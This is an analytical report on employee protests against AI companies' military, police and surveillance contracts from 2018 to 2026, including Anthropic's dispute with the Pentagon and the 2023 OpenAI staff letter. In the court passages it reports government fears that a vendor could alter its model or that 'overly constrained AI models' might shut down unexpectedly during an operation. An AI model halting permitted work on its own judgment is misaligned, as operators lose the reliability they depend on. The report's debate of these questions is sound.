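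Amazon employees wrote to the chief executive, Jeff Bezos, in June 2018. They asked Amazon to stop selling its face recognition software, Rekognition, to police forces and to stop hosting companies such as Palantir that served the immigration authorities. An anonymous employee wrote that October that 450 people had signed. Amazon defended the software as a way to find missing children and trafficking victims, and continued to sell it.

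Two years later, Amazon met the part of the employees' request that concerned the police. In June 2020, during the nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd, it announced a one-year pause in police use of Rekognition and said it hoped Congress would use the time to pass rules. IBM had announced its exit from general-purpose face recognition two days earlier. Amazon extended the pause indefinitely in 2021. The timing of the initial pause suggests that outside politics mattered more than the staff letter, although the letter may have made it easier for managers to consider a pause.

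### Project Nimbus and Microsoft's Israeli customer

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. About 400 of their employees opposed it in an anonymous letter that October because they feared the military would use the services against Palestinians. Google said the contract was for ordinary government ministries and not for highly sensitive or classified work on weapons or intelligence. Time magazine reported in April 2024 that Israel's defence ministry had its own secure entry point to Google's cloud.

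On 16 April 2024, during the war in Gaza, employees occupied Google offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, and police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and more over the following week, and the organisers put the total at about 50. The company said the protesters had disrupted work and kept colleagues out of their workspaces. The organisers replied that some of those dismissed had taken no part. Pichai told staff that Google was a business and not a place to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics, although the company had arranged debates about Maven in 2018.

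Google may also have had little freedom to give in. In October 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Nimbus contract forbids Google and Amazon to restrict Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their usual terms of service. Israeli officials reportedly insisted on this because they expected employees and shareholders to press the companies to withdraw. If so, Israel negotiated this protection before most employees knew about the deal.

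About 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter in May 2024, which Time published that August. They asked the lab's leaders to investigate whether militaries and weapons makers were using its technology through Google's cloud, to cut off any that were, and to create a body to prevent such use in future. They said they were not taking a position on any particular conflict, and argued that military work went against the AI Principles. The lab's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, told staff that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. But the signers had asked about what Google's cloud division sold, and Google kept the contracts.

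In 2025, Microsoft employees interrupted the company's public events and occupied Smith's office to protest its work for the Israeli military, and the company dismissed several of them. In May, the company said a review had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. In August, The Guardian and the same partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud.

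Microsoft opened a new review, and on 25 September Smith announced that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. He said Microsoft did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, and thanked The Guardian for its reporting. The company continued to serve other parts of the Israeli military, so the protesters got only part of what they demanded.

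### The end of Google's weapons pledge

Google's promises on weapons and surveillance were still on its website on 30 January 2025, according to an archived copy that Jewish World Review cited. The company removed them on 4 February. In a blog post explaining why, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, as The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025) reported. They also pointed to global competition over AI, and argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should work with governments.

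The argument has some merit. A company that refuses all weapons work leaves it to competitors, as Google left Maven to Palantir, and some of them may have fewer scruples. But AI's importance to national security was already well known by 2025, and it was one reason employees had wanted a firm rule. Google had also returned to defence contracting well before it changed the text. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, according to The Next Web.

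Google's managers had written the pledge and could delete it without asking staff, shareholders or a regulator. The DeepMind signers had based their main argument on the AI Principles, and Google deleted the relevant passage nine months later. Some of the lab's London staff tried to join a union that spring.

### Moral objections and safety judgments

Most of these letters express moral objections. Many opponents of Maven did not want to help make the drone programme more effective, and better software would have done that. They did not argue that Google's software would misidentify objects. Likewise, a HoloLens that worked perfectly would have troubled the signers more than one that made soldiers ill.

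The four thousand signatures showed that many Google employees did not want to work on war, and the employees knew their own wishes best. The signatures were much weaker evidence about whether Maven was dangerous, because few of the signers had worked on it. Employees in any of the protests were unlikely to be motivated by money, since success would have lost their employers business.

Safety judgments were a minor part of these petitions. Some of Maven's critics doubted that an algorithm should have any role in a lethal decision, which is partly a worry about errors. With Rekognition, the strongest evidence of errors came from outside Amazon. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini reported in 2019 that the software misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women 31% of the time, and almost never made this mistake with lighter-skinned men. Amazon objected that guessing someone's sex is a different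 task from matching a face to a photograph. Better tests could settle that dispute, but not whether the police should have face recognition at all.

Dragonfly's privacy team had a third sort of complaint, which was that their colleagues had not followed the company's procedure. The team's members knew the procedure, so they could see this without taking a view on Chinese censorship or predicting harm.

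### Scarce talent and other explanations

Haydn Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, attributed the early successes partly to a shortage of skilled people. In this account, bargaining power is the ability to make disagreement damaging to the other side while losing little oneself. AI researchers are hard to replace and can find similar pay elsewhere. Estimates of the number of qualified people ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, and specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year.

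Belfield thought it also helped that companies such as Google depend on consumers' goodwill, and that AI researchers formed a close community that attended the same conferences and shared many values. In a small British survey he cited, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers. But few tech workers belonged to unions, and many had signed non-disclosure agreements. He also warned that universities were training more specialists, which could weaken AI workers' position unless demand grew as fast, and that a larger community might be less united.

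He also described staff as a *veto player*, a group whose agreement is needed for change. Management, the government and employees would all have to accept military AI work for it to become widespread. Maven only partly supports this, since Google's employees could keep their own company out but could not stop Palantir from replacing it.

| Case | Money at stake | Customer | Result by the end of 2025 |
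|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | $15 million, with hopes of $250 million a year | US military | Google let the contract lapse, and later dropped its weapons pledge |
| Dragonfly | Access to the Chinese search market | Chinese public, under state censorship | Google ended the project |
| Microsoft and immigration enforcement | $19.4 million | US government | Microsoft kept the contract |
| HoloLens | $479 million at first | US Army | Microsoft kept the contract, then handed over the lead |
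| Rekognition | Not public | US police forces | Amazon paused police use from 2020 |
| Nimbus | About $1.2 billion | Israeli government | Google and Amazon kept the contract |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Not public | Israeli military intelligence | Microsoft cut off some services |

If the scarcity of AI researchers had been enough to make companies yield, Microsoft should have yielded over HoloLens, less than a year after Google yielded over Maven. Microsoft's 250 signers, with no wave of resignations, may have posed less of a threat than Google's 4,000 signers and dozen departures, but that would make the credibility of the threat more important than scarcity. The DeepMind letter also suggests that scarcity is not enough. In 2024 leading AI researchers were more sought after than ever, yet 200 people at one of the best labs in the world changed little by signing. Belfield's paper opens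 with a 2019 remark by Hassabis that AI researchers should "vote with their feet", but few of the DeepMind signers are known to have done so.

Contract size only partly explains which work companies gave up. Google did not renew the small Maven contract and kept the large Nimbus one, but Microsoft also kept its small immigration contract, and Google gave up a potentially huge market in China. A company's existing business may matter more. Microsoft had worked with the Pentagon for four decades, while Google had mostly avoided military work. In 2018 Google was therefore giving up a business it hoped to build, much of which it had built by 2024.

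The customer's identity does not neatly explain which contracts companies kept, either. Nadella's argument about elected institutions fits the US Army and might lead one to expect other companies to keep their American contracts too, but Google gave up an American contract and kept an Israeli one.

Press exposure preceded all the concessions, but it also preceded most of the refusals, so coverage alone can't have been decisive. In the Dragonfly and Unit 8200 cases, journalists had uncovered a specific use that conflicted with the company's own rules, not just a controversial customer. Executives could act on that conflict without conceding that employees should choose the customers. Only two cases support this explanation, and Maven does not fit it because Google wrote its rule only after the protest.

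Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened staff across the industry (Beatrice Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Google cut about 12,000 jobs in January 2023 alone. Laura Nolan also said that after Maven, Google had made organising harder by shutting down its internal social network and many internal mailing lists. These changes help to explain why Google stood firm over Nimbus. But Microsoft cut off Unit 8200 in a year when it laid off about 15,000 people, and only weeks after it had dismissed some of the protesters.

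## The campaigns over military AI in 2026

The Maven petitioners wanted their own employer to give up a contract, but in February 2026 employees of Google and OpenAI publicly backed a competitor, Anthropic, in its dispute with the Pentagon. They hoped that the military would have to accept limits on its use of AI if every leading lab insisted on them. OpenAI signed a contract within hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, and Google signed one two months later.

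### What the Pentagon asked of Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude or block a forbidden use, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

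In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on autonomous killing and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, given what a mistake could do, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

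The objection to autonomous weapons was therefore largely that current models were not safe enough, which might change as models improve. Better models would not resolve the objection to surveillance, which was mainly moral, because they would only make the surveillance more thorough. Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to agree. If he didn't, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.

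The "supply chain risk" label lets the Pentagon exclude a company from supplying sensitive military systems, directly or as a subcontractor. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had until then applied it only to foreign companies.

Hegseth argued mainly that the president and the law should determine how the military fights, and that a supplier should have no veto. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In Hegseth's view, the dispute was about who decides, and Anthropic was asking for a promise that elected officials had no duty to give.

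Michael also feared that Claude might stop working during an operation. He cited Anthropic's ability to alter the model and an occasion when one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

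The argument about who decides is serious, but it is a better reason to choose another supplier than to treat Anthropic as a danger. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. It won in San Francisco and lost in Washington.

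| | Defence procurement law (section 3252) | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the law covers | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a military system | Any person may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
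| Effect | Designation set aside | Designation in force |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government's justification was essentially a four-page memo by Michael, and the Pentagon had already abandoned its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. Lin also struck down Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but said the Pentagon could still buy its AI elsewhere.

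The majority in Washington read the 2018 law more broadly and held that Anthropic's motives didn't matter. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the military can't keep using old versions forever. The judges also took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law targeted deception and sabotage, and warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

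On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

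### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Google and OpenAI employees published their open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", in the last week of February, before Hegseth's deadline. They asked the leaders of both companies to put aside their differences and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

The signers believed that the Pentagon was pitting the companies against each other by making each one expect its rival to accept the terms. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. They hoped to overcome the kind of silence that Kuran described.

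The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company or political group. They also said they verified signatures and let signers withhold their names from the public.

On the evening of 26 February the letter had more than 160 signatures from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI. Two days later it had 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*, and by 10 March it had nearly 900 in all. Some of the later signers may have followed their colleagues, but people also had new reasons to sign, because Trump and Hegseth had since carried out their threats and OpenAI had signed a contract.

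The 573 Google employees were about 0.3% of the nearly 200,000 people at its parent company, Alphabet, and the 93 OpenAI employees were at least 0.9% of OpenAI's staff, based on Axios's workforce figures. Most Alphabet employees do not work on AI, so the share among its AI researchers must have been considerably higher.

Other employees organised separately. More than 100 Google AI staff wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same two limits on Google's model, Gemini, as The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* reported. A coalition of unions and activist groups at Amazon, Google and Microsoft wanted their companies to reject the Pentagon's terms and disclose their contracts with the immigration authorities, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). Some of these groups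 had campaigned for years against their employers' work for Israel, and Anthropic's refusal gave them a new argument for that campaign.

### The court brief and OpenAI's contract

On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. They argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's industrial and scientific competitiveness. Employees of the two companies also filed a brief in the Washington case on 13 March, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, but Anthropic lost there.

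A person could sign this brief without sharing Anthropic's objections. For example, they might have been willing to build autonomous weapons but opposed to the government blacklisting companies over contract terms. The brief is therefore weaker evidence than the open letter of the signers' views on military AI. But signing it carried more personal risk, because they put their names to a court filing against the government while their employers were seeking its business.

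By then, OpenAI had accepted terms that seemed close to those Anthropic had rejected. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied indirectly that it was bad for society when companies abandoned democratic norms because they disliked whoever was in power.

Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics since November 2024, resigned over the contract within two weeks. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "are lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She was objecting partly on moral grounds and partly to how OpenAI had reached its decision. A senior manager is well placed to judge whether the company deliberated, so her resignation is better evidence of OpenAI's haste than of how the military would use its models.

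### Google's classified contract

Google already supplied the Pentagon with AI for unclassified work and was negotiating to extend this to classified systems. On 27 April, more than 600 employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse. They included staff from DeepMind and the cloud division, and more than 20 of them were directors, senior directors or vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026).

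The signers objected on both moral and safety grounds, writing that AI systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes", as Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported. They also doubted that anyone could enforce the contract terms that, according to the organisers, Google had proposed to rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. Google can't observe how the military uses a model on a classified network, and Pentagon policy bars outside companies from imposing controls on its AI systems. One organiser concluded that Google should reject all classified work for now.

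This went further than the February letter, whose signers wanted Google to insist on Anthropic's two limits. Google's engineers were qualified to make this claim because they know what a supplier can and cannot monitor. Anthropic's experience supported the claim, since it too had been unable to check how the military used Claude.

Within days, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). A Google spokeswoman said the company remained committed to the consensus that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

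### The union campaign at DeepMind

In early May, DeepMind staff in London asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Recognition would oblige the company to keep talking to them. They wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore the weapons pledge it had withdrawn in 2025. They also asked for an independent ethics body and a personal right to refuse work on moral grounds.

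The CWU announced that 98% had backed the bid, but only its own members at DeepMind had voted. DeepMind employs roughly 1,000 people in the group that the unions want to represent. If 100 members voted, the 98% was less than a tenth of that group; if 600 did, it was a clear majority. People who had joined a union during a campaign for recognition were also very likely to vote for it. The result showed that the members were united, but it was little evidence of their colleagues' views.

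The talks that followed went badly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, the two unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body that resolves disputes between employers and unions. They asked the committee to confirm that they had enough support to trigger a ballot that would bind the company. A CWU official complained that management had treated the request as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith throughout and had listened to staff who opposed the union as well as those who wanted it.

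The ballot had not taken place by 1 December, when *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) put the number of staff concerned at 1,200. The union would win if more people voted for it than against it, and the organisers hoped that over half the staff would vote. Such a ballot would be much better evidence of opinion at DeepMind than the 98% figure or any of the letters.

Even if the union wins recognition, staff might not get a say over contracts. DeepMind's lawyers argue that the union could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. If they are right, a recognised union could raise military work, but Google would not have to bargain over it. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices after a change in the law. The agreement gives Prospect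 access to staff but no right to negotiate for them.

### Sofia Liguori's resignation

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids, took part in the union campaign until she resigned in October 2026. She began to doubt the company when she learned of Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she stopped working the day after Google announced its classified contract with the Pentagon, using a combination of sick leave and holiday.

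Liguori's objection was mostly moral. She did not want to work for a company that would help to kill people, and thought its technology "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war". More reliable models would not have changed her mind about that. She also worried that the contracts did not require enough human oversight of automated decisions to kill, and in a letter to colleagues she predicted that racing to deploy AI agents in today's society would do more harm than good.

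Her case fits Hirschman's account of loyalty. DeepMind had been a "dream company" to her, and she stayed about six months after her private protest. Leaving freed her to speak, and she published DeepMind's employment contract, which includes a lifelong non-disparagement clause. But she also lost her vote in the coming ballot, and the union lost an active supporter inside the company.

### Why the letters did not stop the contracts

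The February letter could succeed only if both companies held out, and OpenAI signed almost as soon as Anthropic's deadline passed. After that, another refusal would have achieved less because the Pentagon already had a supplier. In April, Google's managers could tell themselves that turning down the contract would cost the company money without denying the military anything.

Refusing had also become much riskier. When Google gave up Maven in 2018, it lost a small contract and some officials criticized it. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of its original agreement. Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company. If so, it probably deterred managers at the other labs, whatever their employees thought.

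Managers may have overestimated the danger, since Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion with one of the designations still in force. But they could not have known in April that this would happen. By then the San Francisco court had temporarily blocked the broadest measures, while the Washington court had just refused to suspend the other designation.

The size of the protest mattered too. About 4,000 of Google's roughly 88,000 employees at the time, or about 4.5%, signed the Maven letter. The 600 who signed in April 2026 were about 0.3% of Alphabet's staff. They included senior people, whose views should count for more with Pichai, but he had little reason to expect many employees to leave. Kalinowski was the only person Nolan named as having left OpenAI over its contract by 10 March, and Liguori did not leave DeepMind until October.

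Steinhorn reported that DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace, that the company worries about losing them and that it has had no layoffs for years, so a general weakening of staff does not explain its case well. The researchers lacked a way to use their advantage together. Union campaigners envisage "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on products such as Gemini. Liguori argued that AI companies couldn't withstand such a strike because their systems need constant maintenance, though she did not think one was close.

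Google and OpenAI could also claim to share their employees' principles. Neither company said it wanted to build tools for mass surveillance, so the disagreement was about whether a contract could prevent such surveillance. That dispute is harder to explain to the public than a refusal to work on weapons, and the evidence that would settle it is classified.

### What backing a competitor says about motive

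OpenAI's staff stood to benefit if Anthropic lost its government customers. Those who signed the February letter asked their company to turn down that business, so greed and loyalty to their employer are poor explanations for why they signed.

But the sacrifice was small. Anthropic's agreement was worth up to $200 million, while investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March. Even if a contract of that size were pure profit, giving it up would have reduced the value of a $1 million shareholding by only about $235. The larger risk was that the government would punish OpenAI as it had punished Anthropic. Anonymous signers shared that risk but avoided most of the danger to their own careers.

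The signers may still have acted out of other kinds of self-interest or loyalty. Staff at any AI company have reason to fear a government that can cripple a supplier over a contract dispute, and the court brief appealed directly to the industry's interests. AI researchers also change employers often, so many signers probably had friends at Anthropic and may have been loyal to their profession rather than to a company.

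Support for Anthropic also does not imply opposition to military work, since Anthropic had sold Claude to the Pentagon and allowed its use in offensive cyber operations. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called Anthropic's limits "a bare minimum". Someone who wanted the military to have excellent AI within those limits could sign the February letter, and so could someone who wanted no military contracts at all. Liguori and the DeepMind organisers wanted far more than Anthropic had asked for.

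The signers' narrower claim was that current models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons. Many of them build and test such models, so they knew much more about this subject than most of the Maven petitioners had known about drone software. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had directed Project Maven, agreed with them, writing that no large language model in its current form should be considered for a fully autonomous lethal weapon. He had spent years trying to bring AI into the military and did not share the signers' employers or social circle, so his agreement is stronger evidence than another hundred signatures from Google would be.

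## The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

In November 2023, about 96% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter telling the board to resign and bring back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. He had his job back by the following night. Only a tiny share of Google's staff signed the April 2026 letter.

Much of the evidence about those days comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor. He accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission in order to enrich insiders, and the case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Altman testified in court, as did Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. The jury also heard recorded testimony from former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley and from Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer.

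Emails and text messages from November 2023 became exhibits in Musk's lawsuit. They were not sworn statements, but the people who wrote them didn't yet know how that month's dispute would end. The record is partial because, as GeekWire pointed out after reading more than 200 of the documents, Musk's side chose them to support his claims.

### From the dismissal to Microsoft's offer

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members at the time. Three worked for the company: Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, its president. The others were Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking for at least a year about removing Altman, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In a deposition in October 2025, he said he had been waiting for a board majority that was not obviously friendly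 with Altman. Three other directors left during 2023, which gave him that majority.

At the outside directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Murati had supplied most of the screenshots in it. On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. They told Murati that night and Altman at noon on Friday. According to Lopatto (2026), Altman testified that he warned them a blog post would throw the company into chaos, and that they told him it was too late to stop it.

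The directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and gave no example. They also removed Brockman from the board. He quit the company within hours, as did the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and a few other researchers. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did.

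Staff asked Sutskever at a meeting that afternoon whether a specific incident had led to the dismissal. He said he couldn't go into details and suggested they reread the announcement, according to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025). On Saturday employees read in an internal memo that the board had not acted because of any malfeasance. So they knew that Altman had probably not committed a crime, but they still didn't know why the board had dismissed him.

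That day, the remaining directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea and that the other directors were much more open to it. The talks ended almost immediately.

By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had the papers ready for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Talks about his return failed on Sunday, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch. Late that night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft with some of their colleagues.

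### The letter and its signers

According to The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge* (2023), the outlet first reported Nadella's announcement at 12:17 a.m. on Monday, California time, and the staff letter at 6:49 a.m. Hundreds of people had therefore signed the letter in the middle of the night.

In a long exchange of texts with Murati that began on Sunday evening, Altman asked whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter, according to Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Murati answered that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors didn't care if everyone quit. According to Particle News's summary of her testimony, employees pushed for Altman's return on their own. They may well have started the campaign themselves, but Altman knew that some version of the letter already existed and took an interest in when the board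 would receive it.

The signers wrote that the board's handling of Altman's dismissal had "jeopardized all of this work and undermined our mission and company". They complained that the board had provided no written evidence for its allegations despite many requests, and had replaced Murati against the company's interests. They also objected that the board had told senior managers that OpenAI's destruction "would be consistent with the mission".

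The threat was slightly ambiguous. The signers wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft subsidiary, where Microsoft had assured them of jobs, but then said they would do so "imminently" unless the board met their conditions. They wanted the directors to appoint two new independent directors, reinstate Altman and Brockman, and then all resign. The new directors they suggested were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Will Hurd, a former congressman who had sat on OpenAI's board until that summer.

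Early reports on Monday counted about 500 signatures. The number passed 700 later that day and reached 738, then 745, of about 770 employees. Field puts it at more than 750. Roughly 20 to 30 people did not sign. Nobody has published their names or reasons, and a few may have been asleep or on holiday.

Murati signed first, followed by other senior managers. Sutskever also signed, although he was still a director and was thus demanding his own resignation. He wrote publicly that he "deeply" regretted taking part in the board's actions, as Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported that morning in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*. Murati texted Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that they were close to having the board resign, and explained, "Ilya signed our petition."

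### The settlement and the WilmerHale review

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a board of Taylor, D'Angelo and the former US treasury secretary Larry Summers. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. As one of the terms, Altman accepted an internal investigation into his conduct, according to *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* (Meyer, 2023).

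The staff therefore got what they cared about most, but not everything they had asked for in the letter. D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, kept his board seat, and Hurd was not given one. The staff had not asked for an investigation in their letter.

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's removal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company.

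WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" is a weak defence of him, since a board can have good reasons to dismiss a chief executive even when it doesn't have to. Outsiders can't check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence, because OpenAI released no written report. The two directors who commissioned the review got their seats through a deal that Altman helped negotiate, though Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence.

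### What the staff stood to lose

OpenAI's employees held *profit participation units*, which were claims on the company's future profits. In autumn 2023, the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a tender offer that would let employees sell these units. The price valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation early that year.

The dismissal endangered this sale. If Thrive withdrew, employees would lose their only good opportunity to sell their units and would be left holding them in a company that might soon have few staff. Those who had planned to buy a house with the money had reason to want Altman back by the end of the week.

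Moving to Microsoft would not by itself have solved this problem. The letter mentioned jobs but not pay. On Tuesday, after nearly everyone had signed, Scott publicly promised OpenAI's staff roles with matching compensation, but he did not explain what Microsoft would do about their units.

Microsoft estimated that absorbing the OpenAI team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to cover their pay and unvested equity, as Nadella confirmed in a deposition, according to GeekWire. That comes to about $32 million for each of 770 employees, although holdings varied enormously. Sutskever alone owned $4 billion in vested shares when the board dismissed Altman, according to *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026). Microsoft's figure was an internal estimate, not an offer, and the signers had no contract that would have held the company to it.

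The tender offer went ahead after Altman's return and closed in early 2024, valuing the company at more than $80 billion. Employees who kept their units gained even more, since OpenAI's valuation rose about tenfold by March 2026.

### Five explanations

If one motive had clearly dominated, it should have left traces in when people signed, what the letter said, and who signed it.

| Main reason | When people would act | What they would write | Who would sign | Who would not |
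|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to Altman | From Friday, before any job offer | A defence of Altman's character | People he had hired or promoted | Staff who had clashed with him |
| Financial stake | Once the share sale was in danger | Demands that would rescue the sale | Staff with many units to sell | Recent hires with nothing to sell |
| Fear of collapse | As executives left and Microsoft began hiring | Concern for the company and its work | Altman's critics as well as his admirers | People who expected OpenAI to survive |
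| No stated reason | After the directors refused to explain | A demand for evidence | Staff who did not know the reasons | The few who did |
| Pressure from colleagues | Slowly at first, then in a rush | Anything | Nearly everyone, once the leaders had signed | People out of reach or with little to fear |

Loyalty fits the events of the first two days well. Brockman, Pachocki and the other researchers resigned on Friday, when Altman had no company to offer them, so their departures are the strongest evidence of loyalty in the affair. Scott wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to express their loyalty and say they would resign. Internal Tech Emails, which republishes court exhibits, dates Scott's email to 7:31 on Sunday morning. Microsoft did not publicly offer anyone a job until late that night.

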